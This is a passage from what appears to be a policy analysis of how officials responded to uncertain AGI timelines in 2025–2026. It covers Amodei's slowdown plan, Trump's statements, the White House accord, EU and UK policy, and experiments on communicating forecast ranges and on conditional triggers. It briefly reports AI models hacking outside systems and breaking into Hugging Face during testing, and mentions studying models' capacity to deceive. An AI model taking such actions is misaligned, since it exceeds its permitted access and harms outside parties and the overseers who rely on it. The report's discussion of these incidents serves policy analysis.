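Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

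This applies the option-value argument to the technology instead of the law. Its weak point is his estimate of how much researchers would learn in a year or two, because there is no track record for such estimates. His account of 2023 is also disputable, because governments could have used that time to train inspectors and write standards even if researchers had little to do.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with governments' help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

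Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that AI development should slow. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), Altman said he would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

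### Trump's answer

On 13 September, reporters asked Trump about the slowdown. He accepted that there could be guardrails, but said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). His main argument was about China. He said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

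The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, as quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). That claim resembles Rinehart's point that existing law already covers many of AI's harms, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June gives it some support. But prosecutors usually act after someone has broken a law, and it isn't obvious which law a company breaks by training a system it later fails to control.

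Trump was sure that the worst predictions were false and equally sure that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", so his position did not depend on uncertain dates. These beliefs can be consistent, since a powerful technology can also be controllable. But given how much he expected AI to change the world, he could not also dismiss the forecasts by saying that AI will never be very capable. He would need a reason to think that people will keep control of it, and he offered only the quality of the president and the power of law enforcement.

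A week later Trump gave a different kind of reason. In a post reproduced in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he wrote that the people warning about AI were "the same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. The warnings that month had come mostly from AI executives and researchers, who had made no such prediction. The twelve-year figure probably comes from a 2018 IPCC report on how far emissions would have to fall by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Trump treated that deadline for action as a prediction of when the world would end.

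People could easily misread warnings about AI in the same way. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize winner whose work underlies modern AI, told senators in mid-September that Congress had about a year to act. Hinton was describing when preparations have to start, and the danger could come years later. But if nothing terrible has happened by September 2027, someone will probably say he was wrong.

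Vice President JD Vance was more careful than Trump. He said that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly", but he found it strange that companies were begging for regulation, which felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". His worry is reasonable, but it concerns the companies' motives and the regulation they want, not when advanced AI will arrive.

### Congress

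The leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives said they wanted safeguards. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, called for "some guardrails, some safety measures" but worried about losing America's lead over China. He proposed one big meeting with industry leaders as the next step and added that "we don't need everybody to panic right now". Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat, wanted "decisive action now" to slow development. He criticised Republicans for letting members go home for the last part of September. Neither gave concrete steps.

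Johnson came closest to the argument for waiting, because he wanted Congress to take time to "do this in the right way". A meeting could help with that, but it would help less in determining whether the danger is two years away or twenty. Johnson didn't say that Congress needed to know that.

Members of Congress had already made concrete proposals. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article based largely on reporting by The New York Times, describes a bill to require safety testing. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted it in April, on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Five months later the bill had not advanced. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns after the Hugging Face break-in but couldn't get enough support. The chairman of the House committee that handles much of this work said that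 a vote on AI legislation probably wouldn't come until 2027.

The Times interviewed more than twenty lawmakers, technologists and policy experts about why governments were moving so slowly. As Parekh summarises them, the obstacles were domestic politics, a lack of technical knowledge, international divisions and fear of falling behind. Many countries were also waiting for the United States and China to move first. Parekh doesn't list uncertainty about AGI dates, though it may well contribute to some of these obstacles, since a legislator who expected superintelligence in 2028 would presumably resist leaving a vote until 2027. But a more precise forecast wouldn't stop countries from waiting for others to act. Governments had the same reason to let others go first on climate change.

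### The White House accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump brought the heads of the largest AI companies to the White House to sign a safety agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

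Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. The accord allows for future "laws or regulations" without saying what they might be. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

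The accord is weaker than any of the laws under discussion, but it is evidence that the administration did not simply ignore the warnings. Basu describes it as Washington's response to "the most alarming run" of AI safety failures so far. In the same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both actions suggest that the administration did not believe its own talk of a hoax.

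The companies' ability to police themselves was already in doubt on the day they signed. That afternoon, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### How much time a slowdown would buy

At the end of November, Amodei proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It had five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on using AI to improve AI, and slower development overall. He still rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build advanced AI first.

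The limit on using AI to improve AI would be a waiting period. When a company has a significantly more capable model, it couldn't use that model to help build later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the period. Anthropic would try a 14-day period on its own.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used his group's model to estimate that a 60 to 90 day period starting in January 2027 would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months. It would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's 14 days, if the company kept to them throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

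Even five months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. His other proposals might make up some of the difference, and the agency could lengthen the waiting period. Lifland thinks a year or two wouldn't be enough. He expects learning to build superintelligence safely to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants a pause followed by an international agreement. They disagree more about how long it takes to prepare for dangerous AI than about when it will arrive. Officials have hardly discussed how long preparation would take.

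### The European Union

In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that the EU's next budget needed to be flexible because nobody could predict where technology would be by the end of the budget period. She told a conference on the EU's budget that when officials negotiated the current budget, they had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that they now expected this in 2026.

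Researchers asked the Commission what the claim was based on, and its sources turned out to include statements by AI company heads such as Amodei and Altman. In November more than 70 scientists signed an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the remark. They had a good point about the sources, since these executives gain when governments and investors expect rapid progress.

Von der Leyen's predicted date now looks better than the scientists expected. By the end of 2026 AI had solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, so she was roughly right about one kind of reasoning. She may have been far too early if "human reasoning" means something broader, such as AGI, for which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a median date of 2050. Because the phrase can mean either, it is a poor basis for a budget or a law.

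In the same month as the scientists' letter, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. It said that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready and that many member states hadn't yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce costs for business. These rules were never a safeguard against human-level AI, and none of the stated reasons concerned when such AI might arrive, though the timing looks odd next to von der Leyen's remark.

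The EU's AI Act shows how long a safeguard can take to come into force. The Commission proposed it in 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024, but some of its main provisions won't apply until late 2027 at the earliest. Parekh says that the scientific panel on advanced models didn't have its members until June 2026 and that the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale in Europe, so it's unclear whether it covered the Hugging Face break-in.

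Defenders of waiting can fairly cite the EU AI Act, because the original proposal preceded ChatGPT by a year and a half and was written with uses like facial recognition in mind. Their opponents can cite it too, because if six years can pass between a proposal and a working rule, a government that waits for clear evidence before drafting will probably be late.

In early September 2026, before Amodei's essay, von der Leyen gathered senior officials to prepare her annual speech, and AI dominated the meeting. The commissioners have since been asking whether tougher rules would hurt Europe if no other country adopted them, but they had reached no conclusion by the end of September.

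### The United Kingdom

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to create them. Ministers usually told Parliament that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point where people use it. A medical regulator, for example, would oversee AI in hospitals.

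This argument is about who should regulate, and knowing when AGI will arrive wouldn't make it stronger or weaker. It works well for a faulty diagnostic tool but not for a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's did, because no regulator of hospitals or banks is responsible for a developer's internal tests. The government funds the AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models and gives ministers some expertise of their own, but the institute isn't a regulator. A British member of Parliament who worked on AI policy also told The New York Times that governments think in years, not weeks or months.

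### Three habits

| Case | Main reason or occasion | Role of uncertain dates |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks and Krishnan, August 2025 | Early predictions had failed | Absent; they thought the early dates were wrong |
| US order and withdrawal, June 2026 | Particular models, finished or close to release | Absent |
| Trump, September 2026 | China; warnings false; existing powers enough | Absent |
| Johnson and Vance, September 2026 | China; need for well-designed rules | Supporting at most |
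| Von der Leyen on the budget, May 2025 | Technology changes unpredictably | Stated, as a reason for flexibility |
| Delay of EU high-risk rules | Standards and authorities not ready; costs | Absent |
| UK ministers, 2025 | Existing regulators should handle most AI | Absent |

Von der Leyen was the only official in these cases who argued openly from uncertainty, and she used it as a reason to prepare for change. The argument for waiting seems more common among scholars and lobbyists than among decision-makers. But officials do handle uncertain forecasts in some recurring ways.

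One mistake is to treat a failed early prediction as if it disproved all the others. Krishnan did this with GPT-5, and Trump did it with a failed prediction about climate change. The mistake is tempting because a specific date is easy to remember and check. If a forecaster says "perhaps 2027, more likely 2032", people will say in 2028 that the forecast failed.

Officials also tend to pick whichever part of the forecast range suits a policy they already favour. Von der Leyen chose the earliest date available as an example of rapid change. Trump expects AI to be more important than the Industrial Revolution when he argues for data centres and for beating China, but expects none of the dangers when he argues against rules. Someone who wants a pause can also be selective, by quoting 2028 and leaving out 2050.

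Governments' most defensible habit is acting on something that has already happened, because incidents are harder to dismiss as speculation than forecasts are. The Commerce Department acted on two existing models, and the accord followed a series of safety failures. The Hugging Face break-in prompted Lieu's bill, helped persuade Amodei to propose a slowdown, and contributed to the new proposals in California.

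But this works only if a small incident comes before a large one and the government can then act in time. It could act in time in June because the Commerce Department already had the power it needed. After the break-in, Congress would have had to create a new power, and by late September it expected to vote the following year at the earliest. If Amodei's 6 to 12 months are roughly right, a law that passes in 2027 and takes another year or two to put into practice will come too late for the danger he described. Lieu's experience also suggests that an incident in which nobody gets hurt may not persuade a legislature to act.

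There are exceptions to this pattern. The order on early access to models and the hotline with China are both preparations for systems that don't exist yet. The EU wrote duties for general-purpose models into the AI Act before any such model had broken into another company's computers. Trahan and Obernolte drafted their bill in response to a company's warning, months before the break-in.

### What public statements can't show

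The reasons politicians give are limited evidence of their motives, because politicians choose them partly for their effect on an audience, as the oil industry's planners did in 1998. An official today might talk about China because voters care about it, while privately thinking AGI is decades away.

The same person can also say different things within days. On 13 September Trump told reporters that he wouldn't downplay concerns about AI. The next day he wrote "I am the Hoax Buster", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the accord. Any one of these statements or actions alone would give a misleading picture of his policy.

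The executives' statements need the same caution. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leader. But Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators before anyone required it to, and its draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't clear evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe.

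Courts learned what tobacco executives thought from decades of private memos, but no comparable record exists yet for the officials in this debate. Whether they support gathering more information may show what they think. An official who says the risks are unclear could support mandatory testing, which would make them clearer without stopping any company from releasing a model. The bill that Trahan and Obernolte drafted in April would have required such testing, but it still hadn't reached a vote when the companies signed the accord in September.

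## Ranges and probabilities as a way of informing decisions

The way forecasters present a forecast may encourage officials to quote only the part that suits them. Experts whose median date for AGI was 2050 also gave roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, but "AGI by 2050" on its own sounds like a reason to wait. A range includes the early dates, but it also gives readers more dates to choose from. Most of the evidence on how people use ranges and probabilities comes from climate, weather and official statistics, because hardly anyone has tested this with AI forecasts.

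### What negotiators did with a climate forecast

The best test on real policymakers took place at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 people there, representing more than 100 countries. Over half were negotiators, and eight of those led their delegations.

The interviewers first asked how much the world would warm by 2100 if countries kept the pledges they had already made. Each person gave a probability for warming of less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C, and more than 4°C. They thought 2 to 3°C most likely. The conference where they were interviewed set the goal of staying "well below 2°C", but their median probability for less than 2°C was only 8 percent. Only 18 percent gave probabilities that added up to 100 percent, so the researchers rescaled the rest.

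The interviewers then described a future in which emissions stayed roughly constant for the rest of the century, and showed what 30 climate models predicted for it. Each person saw one of three charts, chosen at random. All three had a box covering the middle 90 percent of the predictions, with a line at the mean. One chart had nothing else, another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model. The interviewers then asked for the four probabilities again, this time assuming that emissions path.

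About 19 percent of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and 61 percent moved towards it, but mostly not very far. The other 18 percent didn't change their answers. On the researchers' measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the average gap between the policymakers and the models fell from 0.41 before the policymakers saw the forecast to 0.32 afterwards, a reduction of only about a fifth.

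Policymakers who saw the chart with a dot for every model were more likely to move their estimates closer to the forecast, although they rated all three charts equally credible. The extra dots gave no advantage for warming of more than 4 degrees, which is unfortunate because the extreme end of a range often matters most for deciding how much to prepare.

Bosetti and colleagues repeated the test with European business students who had spent months preparing to play countries in a simulated negotiation (140 according to the main text, 113 according to the methods section). The students started with similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecast, and a quarter of them adopted it almost exactly. The choice of chart made no detectable difference to them. Forecasters therefore have to test charts on ministers, or at least on people with similar jobs, to find out which chart works on ministers.

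The policymakers may have moved less because they were more confident in their own estimates. Negotiators, who stayed furthest from the forecast, may also have been reluctant to contradict their country's position. In the manuscript, Bosetti and colleagues called adopting the forecast "the rational thing to do" for anyone without special knowledge. In the journal version, they accepted that people who knew of controversies about the models could reasonably give more weight to their own views.

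That concession applies even more to AI forecasts, which have no comparable theory behind them. An official who gives such a forecast little weight isn't obviously making a mistake.

Plotting each expert's estimate as a separate dot still seems worth borrowing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at only 30 percent. An official who saw only the median would have missed that split. But the dots need to refer to the same event, since experts give substantially different answers when the wording of a question changes. A cluster of dots can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Many of the forecasters who revised their dates in November 2026 were reacting to the same METR assessment,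 so twenty similar estimates might reflect one piece of evidence.

### Whether probabilities improve decisions

The Paris experiment measured only what people believed. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) studied decisions, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes in detail the road-salting experiments behind this work.

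Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated days, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and chose either to salt the roads for $1,000 or to do nothing and risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Over many nights, salting saves money whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17 percent. Students who managed their budgets well won real money.

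In the main experiment, 304 students each received one of four versions of the forecast. One version gave only the expected temperature. The other three added either the percentage chance of freezing, the same chance expressed as days out of 100, or a recommendation based on the 17 percent rule. On average, students who saw only the temperature made decisions that cost about $330 a day more than the best possible ones. The figure was $293 with the recommendation, $223 with the percentage and $205 with days out of 100. Students given probabilities also trusted the forecasts more, and their decisions worsened less when the researchers doubled the size of the forecast errors.

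These figures come from students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who started with the less accurate ones, adding probabilities had no detectable benefit, and trust remained lower even after the forecasts improved. Many officials have already heard AI forecasts that proved inaccurate, so adding probabilities now may help them less than it helped the students who started with good forecasts.

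When the chance of freezing was between 17 and 23 percent, which was low but still high enough to justify salting, students who saw the percentage failed to salt 65 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for those who saw only the temperature. The students who saw the percentage still did better overall, because they wasted less salt on safer nights and salted more often when the risk was high.

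The students seem to have understood the probabilities but not how to use them. When LeClerc asked about their strategies, those who reported a cutoff had set it at around 27 to 31 percent on average, well above the best cutoff. Only 2 of the 155 students given probabilities said they had compared the cost of salt with the penalty.

Many of the probabilities that matter in AI policy are about 20 percent, including Toby Ord's estimate of the chance of transformative AI within five years. A minister who hears that figure may conclude that transformative AI probably won't arrive by then and not consider it further, although a much smaller chance can justify a cheap safeguard against a large harm.

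Telling people what to do isn't enough either. In another experiment, LeClerc explained the recommendation to some students, either with the arithmetic or by describing its long-run benefit. Neither explanation raised trust or made their decisions cheaper on average. Combining the recommendation with a probability worked better, with decisions costing an average of about $1,034 to $1,054 a day, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only the temperature. But even students given both failed to salt on at least half of the nights just above the 17 percent threshold.

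The students had reliable probabilities, learned every morning what had happened, and knew what the consequences of each mistake would be. A ministry preparing for advanced AI has none of these advantages, and it may get to make the decision only once.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some forecasters may prefer a single date because they worry that a range makes them look uninformed. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total.

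In one of four experiments, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a sentence saying that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four experiments, adding a numerical range lowered trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for the source.

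The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent, while others saw an estimated 3.9 percent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1. The range didn't detectably change readers' trust in the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 statistics. In its survey of 10,519 people, a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

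Giving a central estimate with the range also helps. When van der Bles and colleagues told people that unemployment had fallen by "between 17,000 and 215,000", people trusted the number less. When they gave the same range beside the central estimate of 116,000, they detected no drop in trust. Someone forecasting AI should probably give a median with the range, and should avoid saying only that AGI might come sooner or later than expected.

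However, readers may not notice how wide a range is. In another experiment, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Forecasts of 2030 to 2035 and 2030 to 2060 might therefore seem similarly uncertain unless someone explains what the difference means for a decision.

All of these experiments concerned facts about the present. Statisticians could in principle reduce uncertainty about unemployment by counting more carefully, but nobody can settle the date of AGI that way. People also react differently to uncertainty about the future, and many dislike having to act on it. The results are a good reason not to hide a range for fear of losing trust, but people may trust a forecast and still not act on it.

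### Why a wide range can undermine cooperation

A range can cause a different problem when several countries or companies have to act together. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied groups trying to avoid a shared catastrophe. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when nobody knew how much effort would prevent the catastrophe.

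In a second experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied how wide that uncertainty was. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 poker chips costing €0.10 each and up to 10 costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Students also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could end up owing money.

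The students announced non-binding pledges and then made their real contributions in private. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay in a range around 150, with every value equally likely. A computer picked the value at the end. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged | Expected loss one more chip spares its giver |
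|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | 8 of 10 | 98% | Up to €15, if it completes the total |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% | €1.50 |
| 140–160 | None | 55% | €0.75 |
| 135–165 | None | 46% | €0.50 |
| 100–200 | None | 18% | €0.15 |

The six other groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group gave so little that it was certain to lose. With a range of 100 to 200, one group in ten gave enough to have a 7 percent chance of escaping the loss.

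The last column explains the collapse. An expensive chip costs €1 and pays €0.05 back to its giver, so its net cost is €0.95. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the person who gives it. If it lies between 140 and 160, a chip lowers the chance by only 5 points, which is worth €0.75, so a selfish player does better by keeping it. As more players do this, the total falls below 140, where one more chip does not change the risk.

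The dividing line between these cases is a range of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. By contrast, when the threshold is known and everyone else has contributed their share, holding back a single chip costs a player the full €15. Players still need to trust each other, since nobody gains by contributing alone, but those who do trust each other have no reason to cheat.

The players who failed would all have been better off succeeding. With a threshold between 140 and 160, if each student had contributed sixteen chips, the group would have been safe and each would have ended up with €32, compared with €16 if nobody had contributed.

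Learning more about a threshold partway through may help groups reach it, but only if the information is very precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six contributed money over ten rounds to avoid losing 90 percent of what they had left. When the groups knew that they needed $120, nine out of ten raised it. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only three out of ten raised $120. That rose to four out of ten when groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed to between $84 and $156, and to seven out of ten when it had narrowed to between $108 and $132.

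With only ten groups in each version, the improvement from three to seven could be due to chance, although the narrower range clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Only two of the groups that learned of the narrowest range gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes better forecasts will get countries to cooperate, since an AI forecast is unlikely to become that precise in time.

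### What carries over from the games to AI

The threshold in these games is an amount of effort, not a date, so the comparison with AI is imperfect. It fits best where several parties have to prepare something together. Suppose ten countries are building a shared inspection system, and each country's money makes it ready a little sooner. If everyone knew that dangerous AI would arrive in March 2030, a country that withheld its share might be the obvious reason the system was late. If the date could be any time in the next thirty years, each country's share would only slightly change the chance of being ready in time, and each may prefer to let the others pay. A voluntary slowdown by AI companies has a similar problem if nobody knows how much restraint would be enough.

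*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. Decisions about AI may resemble this case, because forecasters disagree about how likely each date is. One group may assign a high probability to advanced AI arriving in 2028, while another considers the probability negligible.

The result doesn't apply to a government that pays for a safeguard and gets most of the benefit itself. If one person had owned all ten accounts in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, an expensive chip would have been worth €8 with a range of 140 to 160 and €2 with a range of 100 to 200, so contributing would have been profitable in both cases. The range is harmful because it gives each player a reason to leave the cost to others, and a national reporting law or a better-protected power grid mostly avoids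 that problem.

Barrett and Dannenberg think countries need a way to punish those who don't contribute, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They don't recommend waiting for a narrower range. This suggests that an AI agreement with penalties would increase cooperation more than further forecasts would. However, the players in their experiment were students in a German laboratory, while real governments negotiate repeatedly and can offer each other things outside the agreement.

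### The few experiments with AI dates

No published experiment seems to have given officials the same AI forecast in different formats and compared their decisions. The closest test gave single dates to members of the public. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them that AI threatening many jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, participants who read the early dates weren't significantly more alarmed than those who read the late one.

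ScienceBlog reports that support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income barely changed either. People given the 2060 date worried more about job losses in the next ten years than people given the 2026 date. The researchers suspect that many people didn't believe the earlier date. If so, an alarming date may persuade people less than a moderate forecast that includes a real chance of early arrival, but nobody has tested that.

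These results fit the stubbornness of the negotiators in Paris. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, short readings about AI risk also did little to change AI experts' beliefs. But the date experiment was about jobs rather than catastrophe, and AI has advanced a great deal since March 2024, so people might now believe an early date that sounded absurd then.

In a larger experiment, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and the economy. They found widespread pessimism about jobs but limited knowledge of AI. This limited knowledge is a reason to define the event in plain words before giving the public a date for it.

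### What a usable range has to state

A forecast of "AGI between 2030 and 2060" does little to help an official decide what to do. A useful forecast defines the event, gives the probability that it will come early, and identifies the decision that probability affects. "Early" should mean before a particular safeguard could be ready, because the same date may be too soon for an inspection treaty but leave enough time for a reporting rule.

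It is easy to put Ord's forecast in this form. His range implies a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within three years. Interpolating between that, his 20 percent for five years and his median of 2038 gives roughly 15 percent within four years and 25 percent within six. A minister considering a four-year safeguard could then read, below Ord's definition of the event:

*If we start now, there is about a 15 percent chance that this kind of AI arrives before the safeguard is ready. If we start in two years, the chance is about 25 percent.*

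This is the same forecast as "2038, with 80 percent of the probability between 3 and 100 years away", but in this form it shows what the delay would cost. If the safeguard would prevent €10 billion of harm when ready in time and none when late, waiting two years adds an expected loss of about €1 billion. The ministry should wait only if it expects the delay to bring savings or information worth more than that.

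The minister should also see how the answer changes with other forecasts. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's dates imply a one or two percent chance of its version of AGI within four years. Because the two events differ, the briefing has to define both and shouldn't average their probabilities.

Even a clear briefing may not persuade a minister who already has a firm opinion, but it can still raise the useful question of what probability would be high enough to justify starting. A minister who thinks 25 percent is too low should be able to answer that, though most of the students salting roads never worked it out.

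## Conditional commitments and triggers

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated event occurs, whatever the date. For example, a government could promise that if tests show a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, no company may release it without safeguards against that use. People who expect such a model in 2027 and people who expect it in 2050 can both support this promise. A minister who can't name a probability that would justify starting work on a safeguard may also find it easier to name an event.

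Suppose the safeguards cost €10 billion. One minister gives such a model a 60 percent chance of arriving within five years, and another gives it 5 percent. If the government buys the safeguards now, it spends €10 billion whoever is right. If it promises to buy them when the model arrives, the expected cost over the five years is €6 billion by the first minister's estimate and €0.5 billion by the second's, so the second minister gives up very little by agreeing.

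Bommasani and colleagues argued in the 2025 version of their article on evidence that people who disagree about when evidence will appear can still work together on the response to it. People already do this in fiscal, climate and disaster policy.

A conditional commitment needs a trigger, which is an observable event or measurement, and someone to monitor it. It also needs a definite response, a realistic preparation time and a party that is bound to act. A government that promises to "act if AI becomes dangerous" has specified none of these. The commitment still depends on an estimate of timing, because the trigger has to occur early enough for the response to be ready.

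### Flood defences on the Thames

London relies on 330 kilometres of walls and embankments along the Thames estuary, and on the Thames Barrier, whose gates close against storm tides. Thames Estuary 2100, a plan published in 2012, sets out how high the defences must be at each stage of the century. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the rate of sea level rise affects the deadlines but not the required heights. The agency expects the existing barrier to provide enough protection only until 2070. A replacement will take many years to design and build, so the agency has to choose one by 2040.

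*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows the method in a chart. Planners extend the recorded sea level forward until it reaches the height at which London needs a new defence. They then count back the time needed for planning and construction to find the decision date. The chart also marks a separate decision date that accounts for uncertainty about the rise.

Officials check indicators such as the condition of the defences every five years and revise the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reported that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan projected. The agency judged a much faster rise unlikely. Five years later, it found that the rise had accelerated in recent decades and that the defences were deteriorating faster.

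The plan's first full update followed in 2023. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the update moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a replacement barrier from 2050 to 2040.

The agency brought the barrier decision forward to leave enough time for planning and approval. A case study by the German development organisation GIZ (2024) gives a lead time of 20 to 30 years for a major change to the defences. The new deadline leaves 30 years before 2070, up from 20. For the defences downstream, the agency had underestimated planning time even though it knew how to build flood walls, and it raised its estimate from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

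Some of the preparation has to happen before the decision. Until the agency chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, including land it will never use.

### Money released by a forecast

A trigger can also be a forecast. Aid agencies have usually assessed a disaster's damage before sending money. With forecast-based funding, they agree in advance who will pay, who will receive the money and which forecast will trigger payment. As the Center for Global Development points out, this avoids the delay of raising funds after the need is clear.

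The United Nations World Food Programme tried this along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020, using two triggers described in *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024). The first required a forecast probability above 50 percent that the river would exceed its one-in-five-year flow for three days in a row. It gave ten days' notice and started preparations, such as phone calls to check who could receive money. The second was met when a five-day forecast put the water 0.85 metres above the official danger level. The agency then sent 23,434 poor households enough cash for about two weeks of food. The money arrived on average seven days before the flood peaked where they lived. After the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash had arrived 100 days after the peak.

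Households that received the money were 52 percent less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. About three months later, their children were 3.8 percent more likely to have eaten three meals the day before, and the adults reported 18.7 percent higher life satisfaction. Two months after that, both of these later benefits had disappeared because the other households had caught up. The study was observational and compared households that had an active account at one particular mobile-payment company with similar households that didn't.

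In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in 438 villages in Nepal and Bangladesh. Households within each country were due the same sum, but some villages received it within days of the flood's peak and others waited a month or more. The early group scored 2.4 percent higher on a measure of diet and reported less depression, but the two groups did equally well once the later one had been paid. Early payment therefore brought a modest gain, providing relief sooner without leaving households worse off later.

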